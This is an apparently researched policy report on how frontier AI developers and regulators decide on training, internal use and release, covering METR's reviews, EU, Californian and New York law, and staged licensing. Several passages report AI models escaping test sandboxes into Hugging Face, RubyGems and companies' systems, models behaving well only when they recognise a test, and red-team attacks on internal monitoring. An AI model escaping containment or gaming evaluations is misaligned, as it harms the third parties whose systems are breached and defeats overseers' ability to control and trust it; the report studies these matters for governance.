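METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report. It agreed because, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it had run its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. This is reasonable evidence in May about a model released in February, but an authority that had to decide before release would not have had it.

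METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. If the model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test reveals little about how it behaves at other times.

The August report set out a much longer argument about misaligned models, in eight numbered claims. These included that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably stop most of the remaining harm. The report also included Claude's own review of the assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed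 low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

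If, as Jurkovic and colleagues reason, a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, that argument will stop holding as models improve, and Anthropic would need better evidence about safeguards just when the risk became serious. Their review was also limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticise its argument but not check its facts.

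### Who decides, and what outsiders may see

Each company makes the final judgment itself. The people involved are as follows:

| Company | Who weighs the evidence | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the risk assessments | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct |
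| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff and subject experts | An "appropriate governance function" that the framework does not identify | Not specified |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its thresholds on these, so the same group has a say in where a threshold lies and in whether the safeguards for a model that crosses it are good enough.

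Outsiders have no vote at any of the three companies, but they can now see much more. For its October 2025 review, METR worked from Anthropic's unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the practice to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

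On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. It gave up that right for the embedded team, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but can still require the removal of certain sensitive material. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo also allows unfavourable findings, with restrictions on what employees say.

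METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence was withheld, but they cannot judge it themselves. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

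Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the team's arrival was announced, answered that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants.

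Anthropic's own criteria are narrower. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but the criteria don't mention friendships. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times, which partly answers Gyges. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can do more than publish a report.

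### The companies' case for discretion

The companies have reasons for making these judgments themselves, and one good reason is that the tests are weak. Anthropic concluded, when it gave up predefined tests in 2024, that a fixed score might have stopped harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still changing. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied much more on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check such benchmarks more easily, but the benchmarks become less useful over time, and a developer can train a model to do well on them.

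Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, had listed the 2026 policy rewrite among the company's failings. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and asked people to judge the company by costly actions it had taken for safety, such as its strong filters against biological weapons and its support for a Californian safety law. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's character, but it doesn't help an outside body much, because a good record in earlier decisions cannot show whether a particular model is above a threshold.

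Cotra accepts that the science is immature but sees this as a reason for companies to publish more of their evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety. But Cotra argues that if companies keep their evidence private and ask people to trust their judgment, nobody else can work out what good evidence would look like, and standards will never develop.

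Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing this information with evaluators in confidence is meant to solve the problem. A public authority could receive it on the same terms and would have less reason to accept a developer's redactions, since it could protect trade secrets by law. It would also have to prevent theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an authority that held every leading developer's confidential evidence would be a far more attractive target.

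## Which of these conditions have laws and bills taken over?

At the end of 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The laws make companies write down their precautions and report serious incidents to the authorities. Most of these duties concern release. California also requires reports on internal use, and the EU's code of practice sets a condition on training, though each company judges for itself whether it has met that condition. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US Congress for stronger rules.

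### The EU's rules, from training to release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the potential to do severe harm on a large scale). The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. A run that uses 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace over 100 days passes the threshold on day 10, but the company knew this when it reserved the chips, so it should notify the Commission early. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before going ahead.

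Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development and use, protect it from attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission said that these duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework and to decide whether the risk from each model is acceptable. They must decide this before going ahead with development or deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce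 it, for example by adding safeguards, and assess it again before continuing.

This commitment is the closest that European or US law has come to the companies' own pause rules. It is broader than Anthropic's old rule, because any systemic risk can hold up training, whereas Anthropic's rule covered only the security of the weights. Anthropic signed the Code and later withdrew its own rule, and it can defend both decisions because signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic can weigh a model's benefits and dangers in a Risk Report and conclude that training may continue. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, could dispute that conclusion, but only after the company had acted on it.

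The European Commission's strongest powers concern release. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may lead to a fine.

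Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but that a company could respond by shutting down the restricted model and using another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which precautions they can require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem.

### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

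Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, also applies this to "product-oriented" work, so a company keeps the exemption even if it hopes to sell the result. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied.

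Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably did not apply, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the duty falls on providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation avoided the problem by giving independent accident investigators authority over test flights as well as certified ones. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built on concepts such as placing on the market, and that using its powers against unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

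In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the July break-in reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. The Commission also seems to think that the Act covers some cases in which models escape from tests. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when the company's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

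The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit may not apply when an agent breaks out of a sandbox. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to gather data. A regulator could argue that a sandboxed test becomes a real-world one when the agent escapes, even though nobody planned a trial there. A company could answer that the limit was written for deliberate trials, which is the more natural reading.

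Apollo Research reads the exemption differently, as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. The Act would then arguably apply once a company releases a system to its own staff, or once people in the EU use the output of an internal system abroad. On that reading, Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding, would have a weak claim to the exemption, and the research model that attacked Hugging Face would have a strong one. For safety, this is the wrong way round, because OpenAI had reduced the research model's safeguards for the test.

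A regulator can also avoid the question by looking at what the company did before the escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That would make the company answerable for poor preparation even if nobody could classify the escape. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument, because the preparation was part of the same research.

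### The Commission's inquiries

By 21 September the European Commission had sent AI developers its first formal requests for information, covering security against threats to the models, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. On 18 September, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

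In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

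On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had already written that requests for information are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, staff and technical expertise.

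### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 gives legal force to companies' voluntary promises but lets each company decide what to promise. A developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds and protects unreleased weights. The law does not specify a threshold at which training must stop, or a level of security. A company that promises a pause must keep that promise for as long as it remains in the framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

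SB 53 goes further on internal use than on training. A large developer has to review its risk assessments and precautions when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. It also has to manage the risk that a model in internal use will get round the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A government would therefore learn of a model like Model 2 even if the company published nothing, but the office cannot forbid the company to use it.

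When it releases a model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under the deception clause, and OpenAI could argue that it does not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

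New York came close to setting a condition on release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

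### How OpenAI turned its thresholds into legal duties

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to serve both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. It adopts much of the company's Preparedness Framework, with some notable differences.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
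|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Areas of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers; in hacking and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat High and Critical |
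| Continued development | Halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may approve it where the remaining risk is acceptable |

The law has widened the range of harms OpenAI must consider. The legal threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands, and the EU Code obliges signatories to address manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and describes no tiers for it. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

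The document OpenAI names as its framework under SB 53 omits the halt at Critical found in its voluntary policy. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. For training, OpenAI says only that it may approve further development when the risk is acceptable, which implies, without stating, that it would otherwise stop. This is the text California can most readily hold OpenAI to, so the dispute over whether OpenAI should have halted work on Astra mainly concerns its voluntary policy.

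Some of the other language is just as loose. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts. It reviews the report on each of its most capable models every six months, but it need not update the report if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. At the 2026 pace of releases, that exception could apply often.

OpenAI assigns responsibility more clearly here than Google does in its framework, so a regulator at least knows which legal entity to pursue. One subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for compliance in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk.

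### Federal testing in the United States

The federal government had not made testing before release compulsory by the end of November, so a developer that let federal agencies test a model, as OpenAI said it would with Astra, did so by choice. In June, Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

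Set side by side, the existing rules look like this:

| | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission; signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | Same condition for signatories, but the Act's reach is disputed | Report to the AI Office; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Published framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Risk summaries to the state, usually every three months | Public report on the model |
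| New York, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California; the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped |
| US federal government | No licence or compulsory testing | No licence or compulsory testing | Voluntary testing |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Amodei's proposals became more demanding during the autumn. In September he wanted embedded evaluators in every company, an agreed pace of development among democracies, and talks with China. On 30 November he set out five principles for a US law, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

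1. Companies assess the risk each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
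5. The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. None of the instruments described above includes this power. Amodei adds that officials should follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

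The first principle leaves a gap because it ties the assessment to the start of training a new model. The large run that OpenAI restarted in August 2026 was for future versions of an existing model, so a company might claim that no new model was involved. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed for frontier reinforcement learning runs would suit such work better.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. How much a wait slows research depends on how often companies produce new models. If a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research about 12% of the time, during which the company can still use older models. At that pace, a 120-day wait would prevent any model from contributing to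 its immediate successor.

Anthropic had also prepared a draft bill, which Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. This threshold closely matches California's definition of catastrophic risk and is far lower than the level of harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Proving that a model posed such a threat before it had caused any harm would be difficult, and the draft's practical strength would depend on who had to prove it.

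OpenAI has asked for less control over training. On 10 September it called on Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). If deployment means release to customers, such gates would not have stopped the July test. OpenAI also backed a measure that would require third-party safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). On 15 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would slow down without waiting for legislation, and that pacing is not the same as stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*, 2026).

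### Objections from both sides

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The most common argument against slowing American companies is that China would catch up. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of weights and research secrets. The speed limit would then depend on controls that the US government has to enforce abroad, which doesn't address the concerns of people who think those controls will be evaded. The same measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

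A block on training, unlike a block on release, may also stop a harmless model from being built, so that nobody can ever examine it. The EU exempted research because it did not want to undermine scientific work. Compulsory assessments also cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, which is a reason to copy California's revenue threshold. But such a threshold would miss a well-funded new company that has trained a dangerous model and sold nothing.

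Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports many of them but regards even Anthropic's best practice as "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anyone who already believes this would reject the premise of a law that moderates the pace. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate" and that even staff at the companies feel powerless to control the pace.

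Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that a federal act should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the rules. If Congress instead overrode state laws with a bill about testing before release, it could abolish California's reports on internal use without replacing them.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto anything that passes. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to enact a licence for training.

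## How could an international licence be divided into stages?

At the end of 2026, each company decides whether to train its next frontier model. If governments took over that decision by treaty, they would have to choose when to make it. They could require a single permission before training, separate permissions for training and release, or separate permissions for training, internal use and release. Deciding later would let the licensing authority learn more about the model, but by then the developer would have spent more and the weights might already be dangerous.

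### One approval, two or several

| Structure | When the authority decides | Evidence that exists | What the developer must show | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | Before training | Plans for the run, results from earlier models, forecasts | The strongest model the run could plausibly produce would be safe to train, use and sell | The run does not start |
| Two approvals | Before training | The same | Security and containment would hold for that model | The run does not start |
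| | Before release | The finished model, its test results and the developer's experience of using it | Misuse safeguards work and the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer keeps the model but cannot sell it |
| Several approvals | Before training | As for one approval | Security and containment would hold | The run does not start |
| | At checkpoints | A working but unfinished model | The model will stay below the next threshold until the next checkpoint, or the precautions for that threshold are ready | Training pauses and the developer keeps the checkpoint under guard |
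| | Before internal use | The trained model in isolation, alignment tests, logs of its conduct in training | Monitoring and access limits would contain a model that misbehaves | The model stays in isolation, where the developer can retrain it |
| | Before release | All of the above and a record of internal use | Misuse safeguards work | Staff go on using the model within the internal limits |

With a single approval, the authority has to judge everything before training, when it knows least. A strict authority would refuse almost every run, and a lenient one would accept developers' promises. The advantage of deciding this early is that a refusal does little harm, because the developer has spent almost nothing and there are no weights to steal.

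A licence with two approvals would follow the companies' own division, requiring security before training and misuse safeguards before release. The weakness of this design is the period of testing and internal use between the two approvals. The Hugging Face attack happened during that period, and Anthropic's Model 2 would never have been used beyond it.

Requiring several approvals closes this gap but takes more examiners and more time. It also requires careful definitions, because reinforcement learning has no natural end and a developer could keep a model "in training" indefinitely while its staff used it. The authority would do better to define internal use by what the model can access, such as the company's source code or the internet, than by whether training has finished.

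The authority could let some stages proceed without a new application. For example, the training permit could allow the run to continue past a checkpoint unless the tests give a warning. This saves time, but it treats the authority's silence as consent, so it suits the early checkpoints of a run better than the step to internal use.

### How the United States licensed reactors

American regulators have tried both a two-step and a one-step licence for nuclear power stations. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a company had to prove before building.

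In January 1956 a company applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers were at best noncommittal about whether it would be safe to run, but the Commission issued a construction permit that August on condition that the company later show the final design to be safe. Three labour unions objected that the Commission should have settled the reactor's safety before construction. The Commission answered that it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run safely at this location, that it would apply a stricter test before operation, and that it had not committed itself to granting an operating licence. An appeals court agreed with the unions, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit.

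Justice William Douglas dissented, finding no separate, weaker safety standard for construction permits in the Act. He also warned that once a company had invested millions, there would be pressure to approve the reactor, since no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that never runs. The Commission later licensed the reactor, Fermi 1, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though without serious harm to the public.

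The industry had the opposite complaint, that the second step let opponents and new rules stop a plant after the company had paid for it. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, introduced a combined licence, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. A company now gets permission to build and operate a plant in one licence, often for a design the Commission has already certified. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the Commission checks the results before the company loads fuel. The Commission issued the first of these licences for new reactors to the Vogtle station in Georgia in 2012, and the first of the station's two new reactors began commercial operation in 2023.

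The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows what the industry feared. The Long Island Lighting Company built it between 1973 and 1984, and the cost reached about $6 billion. Halfway through, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned many residents against the plant and led to stricter federal rules on evacuation. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that people could not safely leave the area in an emergency. The Commission still allowed low-power tests in 1985 and granted a full-power licence in 1989. By then the company had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which never ran commercially.

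Shoreham supports Douglas's fear as well as the industry's. The federal regulator approved the finished plant, and the effective opposition came from a county and a state that had not authorised its construction. An AI authority that approved a training run would likewise find it awkward to refuse deployment of the resulting model. It could reduce that pressure by having different people make the deployment decision.

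### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure from the 1956 case would suit a training permit. The Commission's regulations let an applicant leave out technical information that did not yet exist, provided the applicant listed what was missing, why, and roughly when it would follow. An AI developer could similarly list the abilities it cannot forecast and the checkpoints at which it will test for them. The construction permit also had a latest completion date, after which it normally expired. A training permit should expire too, because better algorithms would let the same computing power produce a more dangerous model a year later.

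The weaker test at the first step is less suitable for AI. A reactor without fuel poses no radiation risk, so the Commission could leave hard questions until later. An AI permit can postpone questions about customers' misuse, but it needs strict security requirements from the start because a half-trained model can already be worth stealing.

A combined licence works only if the regulator can describe in advance what the finished plant must do. An AI authority could set such requirements for security, record-keeping and the means of stopping a model, but not for the model's abilities or conduct. It should therefore settle the first three once, before training, and decide the other two separately.

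A reactor that is refused an operating licence is worth little, but a developer whose model is refused a deployment licence can retrain it, sell it only to vetted customers or use it internally under restrictions. These options reduce the developer's loss, and so the pressure on the regulator to approve the model. However, a model may be out of date within months, while a reactor earns money for decades, so a licensing delay that a power company could survive might cost a developer most of the model's value.

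The process was also worryingly slow. The unions' challenge took almost five years, long enough for an AI developer to train many generations of models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who can stop AI laboratories, points out further limits to such comparisons. Older regulators dealt with slower technologies inside one country, and with risks that people could describe beforehand and mostly reverse. They never had to examine something that could understand the examination and plan around it.

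### What the international proposals would control

Proposals for international oversight place their controls at very different points.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the licensing of companies to national regulators. The idea comes from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards and audits how well each country enforces them, but does not license pilots or airlines. The United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

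The standards would cover both development and deployment, so the scheme could accommodate any number of stages. Trager and colleagues propose that countries should eventually have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Sanctions usually fail because governments have to act together to impose them, but this requirement would make sanctions the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. The scheme is weakest against internal use, because customs officers can identify a banned product more easily than they can discover that a company used an unlicensed model to help design an ordinary one.

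A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, puts nearly all its controls on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
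| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Prohibited |

A run in the middle band already has stages. The developer first submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors must then both give written approval on site and check that the run uses only methods from an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour. It also agrees in advance on small changes the developer may make without new approval, which any staged licence could do.

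The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no separate approval for internal use or release. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people run it, which would be more intrusive. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their plan, likewise finds that avoiding dangerous models would cost far less than containing them. Leaving out the later stages makes sense if the limits on training are low enough. The ban starts at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would stop all current frontier development. The separate limit on further training of existing models would also cover large reinforcement learning runs like the one OpenAI restarted in August 2026. A government that wanted to permit frontier models under conditions would need the later stages.

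*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), by contrast, proposes a global standard for deployment alone. It would score a system for each particular use on risk, alignment, effects on others, control and ease of auditing. The paper justifies this by comparison with aviation, medicines and finance, claiming that all other safety-critical technologies are certified at deployment. American reactors do need permission to operate, but they also need it before construction, so the comparison does not justify leaving out training. Scoring each use might work well for an AI system in a hospital, but it does not address stolen weights or a model that escapes from a test.

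Amodei's plan for a deal with China falls between these approaches. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal would require testing before release, limit how fast AI may automate its own development, and ban some uses, such as designing biological weapons. The testing condition therefore applies to release and the automation limit mainly to internal use, but the deal would not require a permit for a training run itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

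### A model taken through a staged licence

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations, six times as many as its last approved model used. It has computing power equal to 300,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running at 40% of its rated speed, this hardware performs about 10²⁵ operations a day. Pretraining takes 60 days and reinforcement learning 30. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, a day of training costs $14.4 million.

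The licence requires tests each time training compute doubles from the 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations used for the last approved model, so tests are due at 3 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer also needs approval before reinforcement learning, internal use and release. Each assessment takes 14 days. The authority has already set out the precautions it will require for each threshold.

| Day | What happens | Result | Computing cost so far |
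|---|---|---|---|
| −45 | The developer applies, and inspectors examine its security | Training may start on day 0 | None |
| 30 | Evaluators test the first checkpoint while training continues | No warning by day 44 | $432 million |
| 60 | Pretraining ends and the run pauses for tests | Reinforcement learning in isolation may start on day 74 | $864 million |
| 89 | Evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous hacking ability, and the run pauses | After 10 days inspectors confirm the precautions, and training resumes on day 99 | $1.08 billion |
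| 114 | Training ends and evaluators test the model in isolation | Limited internal use may start on day 128 | $1.3 billion |
| 158 | The developer reports on 30 days of monitored use by a small group | Wider internal use may start, and the authority considers release | $1.3 billion |
| 172 | The authority decides on release | Customers get the model | $1.3 billion |

The pressure to approve grows as the developer spends more, as the cost column shows. Refusal on day 0 wastes some planning, but refusal on day 172 leaves the developer with a product it spent $1.3 billion to train and cannot sell. Checkpoints limit the loss, and a reactor has no equivalent. If the developer had not had the hacking precautions ready on day 89, it could have gone back to the day 60 checkpoint and trained it on different tasks, losing 15 days of reinforcement learning, worth $216 million, instead of the whole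 run.

With only two approvals, there would be no pauses on days 60 and 89. The authority would also not learn of the hacking ability until the developer applied for release, when staff might already have been using the model for weeks.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after its first Critical warning about the model on 7 August. In the example, the same interval is 83 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already trained Astra when the warning came, while the hypothetical developer still had half its reinforcement learning to do. Counted from the end of training, the developer's interval is 58 days, still more than twice as long.

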